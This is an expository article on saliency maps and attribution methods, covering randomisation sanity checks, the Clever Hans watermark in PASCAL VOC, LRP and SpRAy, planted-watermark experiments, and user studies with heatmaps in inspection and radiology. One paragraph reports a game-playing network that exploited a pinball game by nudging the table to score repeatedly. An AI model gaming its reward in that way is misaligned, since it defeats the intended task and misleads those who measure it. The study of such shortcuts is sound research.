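*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. The first randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it. Averaging out the noise in the maps made gradient-based methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap between methods, for example from 0.50 to 0.46 SSIM for one network.

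The second version, Efficient MPRT, does not compare maps directly. It sorts the attribution values into bins, calculates the entropy H = −Σ pᵦ log pᵦ, where pᵦ is the share of values in bin b, and measures how much the entropy grows when all the weights are random:

score = (H_random − H_trained) ÷ H_trained

This score is based on the idea that a random network should yield a more disordered map. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this score, contrary to the original result. But entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, not where. If the highlighted region moved from the bird to the sky without changing these frequencies, the score would be zero.

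Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are, by making small changes that should not affect the ranking of methods and large changes that should. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the original test averaged 0.61 across 16 settings, the noise-reduced version 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65, so the revisions improved reliability only modestly. All the saliency methods they examined responded to randomisation to some extent.

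Researchers still use the original test, and its results are easy to overinterpret. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies it to a network that detects diseases in photographs of apple leaves and other crops. After the classifier layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were randomised too. *FedXCrop* calls this a partial failure and attributes it to low-level image structure unrelated to what the classifier learned. The objection by Binder and colleagues suggests that the learned lower layers may instead have kept shaping the map until they were also randomised. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

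A better design also compares the maps with the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather model, using five sets of random weights. It measures how much the trained model's map resembles a random model's map, and how much each resembles the input weather data. Researchers can then see whether the two maps are alike merely because both copy the input.

### What passing and failing establish

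A method fails the test if its map stays the same when the weights change. For the network and images tested, the map then carries no information about those weights. This is enough to reject it as a debugging tool in that setting, provided that the network's behaviour did change and the similarity does not come from shared black pixels. Failing the test does not show that the method is useless for every task, as the experiments by Yona and Greenfeld demonstrate.

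Passing the randomisation test shows only that the weights affect the map. A program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and colour the pixels with its output. The map would change completely with every new set of weights, so the program would score very well on the test, but the map would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. To check whether a map is faithful, researchers need a network whose decisive cue they know, such as a watermark planted in the training images. Passing also doesn't show that people learn anything from the map. Grad-CAM passed the test but did not help participants predict the fox classifier's outputs in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

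### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis found statistically significant responses in some brain regions because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests on pure noise gives a positive result.

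*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that maps from random networks are the same kind of false positive. It cites similar findings for other tools, including sparse autoencoders that find seemingly meaningful internal features in random language models. Its proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, made from a limited sample of the model's behaviour. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

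L(e) = average over the questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them or ask more questions.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how the right attribution depends on the question. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give ½ to each input. Only x₁ matters if the question is how the output changes when one input rises slightly, but both matter equally if the question is what happens when one input returns to zero, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero.

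Researchers should also test the explanation against an explicit alternative, the null hypothesis. One of the paper's experiments uses a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. This probe predicts whether a film review is positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. If it does better than guessing, the explanation might be that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. The null hypothesis is that the probe would do just as well on a network with BERT's architecture and random weights.

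Testing this requires more than a comparison with guessing. The researchers trained probes on BERT and on 100 randomised copies of it, using 1,000 sentences, and calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe is at least as accurate) ÷ (100 + 1)

For a p-value below 0.05, the probe on BERT must do better than the probes on at least 96 of the 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on random networks. Random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review.

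The result shows that the probe's success is not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, and its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always chooses the most common category.

The right comparison for a trained network depends on the claim. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The researchers wanted to know what a language model's layers add to its learned word representations, so they kept those representations and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly,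 and the difference between random and trained layers was clearly significant by the final layers.

For saliency maps, the paper suggests measuring how well the attributions match the real effects of changing the input, first in the trained network and then in random ones. This comparison could reject an accurate method. In a linear model, integrated gradients exactly matches the effect of resetting each input to its baseline, whether the weights are learned or random. The trained model would therefore have no advantage, and p would be 1. A fairer null hypothesis for faithfulness is that maps from random networks predict the effects in the trained network as well as the trained network's own map does.

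## The watermark in the horse photographs

The best-known watermark in research on explanations got into its dataset by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs with 20 labels such as horse, car and aeroplane. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that calculates statistics over many small patches of a photograph. Both recognised horses very accurately in the test photographs.

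The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which distinguished them from photographs of other things. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely look through every picture in a dataset, and this one had 9,963. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag helped the classifier there too, and the problem didn't show in its accuracy.

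The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from its owner. The horse watermark has since become a standard example of the same effect in machine learning. BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, uses a horse watermark to introduce later research on detecting such shortcuts.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the pixels. It starts with the score for one class and works back through the layers. Each unit j has a share of the score, Rⱼ, and passes it to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

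Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The contribution zᵢⱼ is typically the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j. If two units contribute 3 and 1, and unit j has a share of 8, that share is divided into 6 for the first and 2 for the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' attributions add up to the model's output. In the first layer, the activations are the pixel values, so a pixel with a value of zero gets an attribution of zero.

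Contributions can be negative, and the rule becomes unstable when they nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a share of 1, the two units would get 30 and −29. A variant called LRP-ε limits this by adding a small number to the divisor. Another variant, LRP-αβ, divides the share separately among the positive and the negative contributions. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, the same two units would get 2 and −1.

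### Editing the photographs

The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the classifier much less confident that they showed a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a car, and its output changed to "horse".

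These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they show the effect on the output directly. They would be just as convincing if somebody had found the tag by chance. They do not show how much of the classifier's accuracy came from the tag. About four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many horses in other ways.

The researchers also used heatmaps to study a neural network that played a pinball video game better than people do. After the network had trained for a long time, the heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. Watching the games showed that the network moved the ball close to a switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few such nudges.

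### Spectral relevance analysis

Somebody had to look at the right heatmaps to make these discoveries, and a large dataset produces far too many to check by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at a few groups instead:

1. Calculate an LRP heatmap for every photograph of interest, such as all the horses.
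2. Shrink the heatmaps and give them all the same shape and size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering, which works from the similarity of each pair of heatmaps.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find well-separated groups, and inspect those groups.

The eigenvalues in the last step can show how many groups there are. In a made-up example, two heatmaps highlight the horse and two highlight the tag. Heatmaps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and those of different kinds 0.1. The program puts these similarities in a table W and calculates L = D − W, where D is a table with each heatmap's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump from 0.4 to 2.2, called an eigengap, comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. If heatmaps of different kinds had a similarity of 0, the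 second eigenvalue would also be 0.

SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events. The remaining two relied on the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing upright and wide heatmaps to the same shape puts it in different places. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where they are bright, so a person still has to work out what the bright areas show.

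SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the edges of pictures that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand. After SpRAy revealed it, they padded the pictures in other ways, and the network's output changed strongly.

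### Cats, dogs and a planted watermark

A watermark stands out visually, so a heatmap might highlight it whether or not the model uses it to tell the classes apart. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a pale, translucent logo to some of them and trained convolutional networks of the same design on three versions of the data:

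- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the mark, so it was a useful clue.
- In the balanced version, half of the photographs of each animal had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

The researchers split the data in five ways and trained five networks for each split and version. They tested every network on all three kinds of data. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a random dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph (guessing gives 0.5).

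| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without marks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data scored 0.92 on the confounded test but 0.79 on the balanced test, where the mark no longer indicated the class, so they had learned to use the mark. They had also learned to use other features, because a program that used only the mark would score 0.80 and 0.50 on those tests. Networks trained on balanced data did equally well on every test.

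If heatmaps can detect shortcuts, they should emphasise the mark much more for the first group of networks than for the second. Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test photograph, one with the mark and one without, and calculated

relative importance = average attribution of the mark's pixels ÷ average attribution of all pixels

using the size of each attribution and ignoring its sign. A value of 2 means that the mark's pixels count twice as much as the average pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the same kind of ratio to follow a network as it learned the video game Breakout, in which its heatmaps gradually shifted towards the corners where it had learned to dig tunnels.

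The five methods were LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which also compares the picture with a baseline) and Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation. With all five, the relative importance was around 2 when the mark was present and around 1 when it was absent, in all three groups of networks, including those trained only on pictures without the mark.

Clark and colleagues then calculated what percentage of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The table compares only the networks trained on confounded and balanced data.

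| Method | Mark present or absent in the test photograph | Mark informative or uninformative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 70 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 67 | 3 |

With all three groups of networks included, the presence of the mark explained between 45% and 67%. It also explained 39% for a simple edge detector and 51% for raw pixel brightness, neither of which involves a trained model. Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mainly on what stands out in the picture. Placing the mark at random positions led to the same conclusion.

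The 2 to 3% somewhat understates the effect of training, because the presence of the mark accounts for most of the variation and leaves little for anything else to explain. Whether the mark was informative accounts for roughly 5 to 10% of the variation that remains. All five methods gave the mark slightly more importance when it was informative, and the difference was statistically significant. But the two cases overlapped so much that an analyst with a single heatmap could not have told whether a network had learned the shortcut.

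Ignoring the signs of the attributions may also have hidden a difference between the networks. The mark's attributions for the "dog" score should be mostly positive in a network that uses the mark as evidence for dogs, but there is no reason to expect either sign to be more common in one trained on balanced data. Sundararajan and Taly had raised a similar objection to the randomisation test.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues made brightness a clue in 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles by darkening the whole picture for half of the animals and lightening it for half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these photographs relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer indicated the class. Each pixel had separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, so the researchers could measure how much of the total attribution went to lightness.

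Four of the five methods attributed more to lightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. As one would hope, deconvolution gave lightness more weight in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness. The effect was small, and deconvolution had failed to single out the shortcut in the cat and dog photographs.

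### The same picture with reversed numbers

A computer usually stores black as 0 and full brightness as 1. Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with the numbers reversed, so that 0 meant full brightness and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them performed just as well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the mark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained on marked photographs, and showed no visible change for the others.

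These methods multiply by the pixel value, or by its difference from a baseline of zero, which explains most of the reversal. Suppose a model adds the brightness of two pixels, one in the mark (0.9) and one in a dog's dark fur (0.3). Their attributions are 0.9 and 0.3. Reversing the numbers changes the pixel values to 0.1 and 0.7, so the model has to calculate 2 − 0.1 − 0.7 to get the same output of 1.2. The attributions are now −0.1 and −0.7. The model treats the picture as before, but the fur pixel now appears more important than the mark pixel.

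Both pairs of numbers are correct relative to their baselines. A baseline of zero is a black picture in the first case and a white one in the second, and a pale mark differs more from black than from white. But the choice of baseline determines whether the attributions highlight the mark, and a person who wants to know whether the network uses the mark has no reason to prefer either baseline.

With deconvolution, which does not multiply by the pixel values, the mark remained prominent after the reversal. It also remained prominent with LRP-αβ, at least for networks trained on confounded data or without marks. LRP-αβ uses the pixel values, so multiplication cannot be the whole explanation.

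### Suppressor variables

A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that carries no information about the answer. Suppose we want to measure a signal s, but our instrument records s plus some unrelated noise n. A second instrument records only the noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 5, the model calculates 8 − 5 = 3. Relative to a baseline of zero, x₁ gets an attribution of 8 and x₂ gets −5. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. x₂ alone gives no information about the signal, but the model can't remove the noise from x₁ without it.

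A translucent watermark can play the same role. Where it covers a dog's ear, each pixel mixes the colours of the ear and the mark. The network may use parts of the mark over plain background to estimate what to subtract from the ear. The mark's pixels would then influence the output, even if the mark were equally common on cats and dogs.

An analyst who sees the mark highlighted may wrongly conclude that the network uses it as a shortcut, and try to stop the network from using it. Clark and colleagues warn that this could make the network worse. They give the similar example of a model that predicts reoffending, which might use race or sex only to remove their influence from other features. An attribution chart would show that the model uses race or sex, but not that it uses them to correct the other features.

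Deletion tests don't solve the problem. In the example with the two instruments, replacing x₂ with zero changes the output from 3 to 8, so x₂ looks important. The model does rely on x₂, but that doesn't mean x₂ is informative. Examining the data separately can distinguish a shortcut from a pure suppressor, because only the shortcut correlates with the answer. For a watermark, one can count how often it appears in each class. For this reason, Clark and colleagues recommend combining the model with statistical tests of individual features.

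Suppression does not explain their main result, however. They found that the mark was less important for networks trained on balanced data than for networks trained without it, whereas suppression should have made it more important.

### Do the attributions still describe the model?

One can object that an attribution method should describe the model, not the statistics of its training data. A network may respond to a watermark that carries no information about the class, and a faithful heatmap should then highlight the watermark.

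The performance figures support this objection for the networks trained without marks. Their AUROC was 0.90 on unmarked photographs, but 0.87 when half of each class had the mark and 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their outputs. Because they did worst when it was mostly on dogs, it seems to have pushed their scores towards "cat" on average. An analyst who concluded from the heatmap that the mark influenced these networks would have been right, even though the networks had not learned to use it as a shortcut.

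The networks trained on balanced data are harder for defenders of heatmaps to explain. Their AUROC was 0.89 on every test, so the watermark did not noticeably affect their performance, yet the attribution methods gave its pixels nearly as much importance as in the networks that had learned the shortcut. Perhaps these networks used the watermark as a suppressor, or the methods highlighted it only because it was bright. One could test this directly by adding the watermark to photographs, measuring how much each network's score changes, and comparing the changes with the attributions.

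The reversed colours are stronger evidence against the objection. A heatmap that showed how much a network relies on the mark should not depend on whether the computer stores black as 0 or as 1.

Some evidence also supports the original horse heatmaps. If LRP had highlighted the source tag only because it stood out, it should have done so for both classifiers. It did so only for the Fisher vector classifier, and the edits confirmed that only this classifier depended on the tag. The comparison is imperfect because LRP needs different rules for the two kinds of model. Clark and colleagues' results do not directly apply to the Fisher vector classifier, because they tested only convolutional networks. An edge detector would also not pick out plain blue padding, although a method that multiplies by pixel values could highlight it for being bright.

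The discovery of the horse shortcut therefore still holds, because it is based on the edited photographs. Clark and colleagues question whether, without such edits, a highlighted watermark shows that a model has learned a shortcut. They suggest re-examining other apparent successes, since brain lesions and cancer cells, like the watermark, tend to stand out from their surroundings.

### Shortcuts in X-ray diffraction

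Materials scientists send X-rays through a sample and record the scattering pattern. Crystals produce bright peaks called Bragg reflections, whose positions and strengths depend on how the atoms are arranged. Neural networks can learn to read these patterns, and researchers use heatmaps to check whether the networks have learned the physics.

*Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) describes a check that resembles SpRAy. The check calculates integrated gradients for the patterns that a network classified correctly, combines them into one "fingerprint" for each crystal type, and clusters the fingerprints. The paper concludes that the network relies on physically meaningful features.

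The fingerprints are not enough to support this conclusion. The peaks have the highest values in the pattern, so a method that multiplies by those values will tend to emphasise them even if the network has learned little about crystals. Similar crystals also produce similar patterns, so clustering the raw patterns as well would show how much of the grouping comes from the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues made such a comparison with their raw photographs. Leaving out the misclassified patterns also removes cases where a bad strategy might be easiest to see.

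A study by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University, published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, found a shortcut by comparing two networks. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks estimated how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, was in each of two crystal forms. One had first trained on ordinary photographs, and the other had trained on simulated diffraction patterns as well. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

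The two networks were similarly accurate in conventional tests, but heatmaps and robustness tests indicated that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections. The heatmaps are stronger evidence for the first network, because one wouldn't expect a method that merely highlights conspicuous features to pick out faint background noise. Such a method would highlight the bright Bragg peaks whether or not the second network used them, so the robustness tests matter more for that network.

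The simulated patterns are a plausible reason for the difference. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used a simulator to generate patterns for this type of alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. A simulator calculates the reflections from the crystal structure, so its patterns need not contain the noise of a particular laboratory instrument. A network trained first on these patterns has to learn from the reflections before it is exposed to any instrument noise that happens to match the right answers.

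## Heatmaps for factory inspectors and radiologists

Heatmaps may help factory inspectors find a missing component or radiologists find a small lesion, which is a more practical use than checking what a network has learned. The strongest evidence that they do comes from two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). All participants saw the same AI scores for the images, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. This design separates the effect of the heatmaps from that of the scores.

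### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with 48 workers who had almost 14 years of experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographed circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. The AI scored each board from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often it was. They could also look at a picture of a faultless board.

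In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. The AI score worked the same way, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps.

The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless images passed + share of faulty images caught)

A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The table gives averages in per cent.

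| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists between ten and eleven seconds per X-ray, with or without heatmaps.

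The radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps, so their entire gain came from fewer false alarms. Judging by the averages, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 clean X-rays without heatmaps and in about 10 with them. With heatmaps, the workers missed fewer defective boards (about two instead of five) and also rejected fewer good ones (fewer than one instead of about eight).

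Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to experts following the AI more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. Following it when it was right mattered far more. The AI misjudged only five images in each experiment, so there were few mistakes to correct. With heatmaps, the average worker corrected about half a mistake more, while the average radiologist corrected about a third of a mistake less. The average worker also correctly followed the AI on about ten more boards, and the average radiologist on about four more X-rays.

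The AI alone was more accurate than the people who saw only its score, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, so following it more closely was a good strategy. A heatmap that merely made the AI more convincing would therefore have improved the results too. This can't fully explain the workers' results, because 19 of the 26 with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. But the radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, as one would expect if the heatmaps had made it more persuasive.

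### A map of differences

The factory heatmaps were unusually easy to use because they showed where a board differed from a faultless one. According to the supplement to the preprint of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), the AI had been shown only faultless boards. It compared each new photograph with these using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Adebayo and colleagues had used to compare saliency maps, and gave a low score when the similarity was low. The heatmap coloured each pixel by the size of the difference, so a missing component appeared as a bright patch.

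A worker who sees only the score knows that something may be wrong with a board but has to search all of it. The heatmap narrows the search to one corner, where the worker can check whether the component is there. The worker doesn't need to know how the AI calculates similarity to do this.

Senoner and colleagues point out that the heatmap doesn't change the AI's score, but the location it highlights is new information for the worker. The researchers had expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. But when they repeated the factory task with people from Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects found by 11.3 points, nearly the same as for the workers. These people knew little about circuit boards, so they could hardly have checked the AI's reasoning against expert knowledge, but they could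 look at the areas the heatmap highlighted.

These results apply most directly to searches for a small, visible fault with the help of a good AI. In both experiments, 14% of the images had a defect or lesion, which is more than inspectors or radiologists normally see. But *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps across a broader range of tasks and participants, finds that null effects were more common than benefits. In some studies, people did worse with the maps, and they tended to take a map as a sign that the AI was right.

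### Clinicians and a biased model

A heatmap could also protect people from a bad model by showing that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

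All the clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six patients with the AI's assessment, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

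| Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | AI's answer only | Answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The study did not show that the heatmaps protected clinicians from the biased model. With that model, accuracy was about two percentage points higher with heatmaps than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Some protection is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the harm the biased model did.

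These heatmaps did contain a clue to how the model worked. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse watermark from a similar clue, but they were looking for flaws and could edit the photographs to test their suspicion. A clinician with one patient sees a bright area over some bones, and to recognise the problem they would have to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model uses age as evidence of pneumonia. The heatmap shows only the location, the same limitation that Colin and colleagues suspected in their fox task.

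With the standard model, heatmaps added only 1.5 points to the benefit of the AI's answer. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased heatmaps in the same session may have reduced trust in all of them. The difference between the tasks may also have mattered. Deciding between pneumonia and heart failure involves weighing the patient's history and test results, so being shown where to look helps a clinician less than it helps an inspector find a missing component.

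### How well heatmaps locate disease

A heatmap is a useful guide only if it highlights the right place. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) by comparing the maps from seven saliency methods with areas that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven methods located disease less accurately than a radiologist did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologist was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

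Senoner and colleagues used the same trained network and Grad-CAM for their X-ray experiment, and cite this benchmark as evidence that the method is state of the art at locating disease. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven methods, but lung lesions are often small, so its heatmaps may have marked them less reliably than the factory's difference maps marked defects. This could help explain why heatmaps helped the workers find more defects but did not help the radiologists find more lesions.

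Newer commercial software also does much better with large findings than with small ones. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) examined CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it is hard to see when the patient is lying down. The researchers located the air using CT scans taken within six hours of the X-ray, and counted a heatmap as correct only if it highlighted that region.

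The software found 76 of 114 cases. The researchers estimated its sensitivity (the share of cases found) at 61.0% after adjusting for patients who appeared more than once. Sensitivity was 97.4% for air pockets deeper than 35 millimetres, which are more likely to need a drain, but 44.9% for smaller ones. It was much higher in the upper part of the lung (69.5%) than in the lower part (37.5%). The software gave false alarms in 19 of the 340 half-chests without a pneumothorax, ten of them caused by skin folds. Specialists reading without the software had a sensitivity of 65.6%, although they only had to name the side and each read a different selection of X-rays. The software therefore found the condition about as well as these specialists, but this does not establish that it can mark the location as precisely as a radiologist.

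A heatmap can mark the right area without being faithful to what the network used. Suppose a network recognises pneumothorax by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the air, while an unfaithful one that happened to highlight the air would score well. Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence that CXR-AID doesn't rely on this shortcut, since 45% of the cases it found had a chest tube, compared with 42% of those it missed. That evidence came from comparing patients, and the heatmaps alone could not have provided it.

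### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Nakamura and colleagues also had six intensive-care doctors read X-rays first without the software and then immediately again with its heatmap. The three residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. The three specialists did not find significantly more cases, but their specificity, the share of healthy sides they correctly called healthy, rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. These results don't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's answer, because the software gives its answer by showing a heatmap only when it suspects something. A sentence such as "possible pneumothorax on the right" might have helped just as much, and so might a second look without any AI.

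Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the heatmap from the AI's diagnosis, although they always showed the heatmap first. They asked 40 radiographers and 54 students to look for abnormalities such as fractures in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally learned the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used an AI that did poorly on this task. It had done well on its original test data but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

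| Accuracy (%) | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| AI right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Abnormality present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |

The heatmap made almost no difference to accuracy overall, but significantly reduced it when there was an abnormality to find. Accuracy improved only when participants were given the diagnosis. However, they judged single images in the first two steps and whole examinations, with two or more images each, in the last. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing all the views of an injury together. Many participants also used their phones, whose screens are poorly suited to finding fine fractures.

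A 2025 experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues on breast cancer diagnosis also separates the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's answer, since its simplest condition gave the answer without an explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues report in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) that the 28 clinicians became less accurate as the researchers added confidence scores, maps of the tumour's location and then more detailed maps. More detail also made the explanations harder to understand and did not affect trust.

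Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a benefit. The review accepted comparisons with unaided reading as well as with AI that gave no explanation, so some of the reported benefit may come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In one of those 23, a 2024 experiment, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heatmaps was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led surgeons to change a decision, the new answer was wrong 31% of the time.

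The review found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two reported that they did, one by showing clinicians similar past cases and the other by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that such examples may work better than heatmaps because clinicians have to compare alternatives. The evidence for this is thin. The two studies had 16 and 10 participants, and the largest experiment in the review that favoured example-based explanations tested 118 people who were not medical experts.

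### Pointing to a place and explaining a model

A heatmap can improve someone's work without showing them how the model decides. CXR-AID detects lung nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumothorax, but its heatmap does not show which of them it has found. A doctor can still look at the coloured area, recognise a pneumothorax and make the right diagnosis while learning very little about how the software works.

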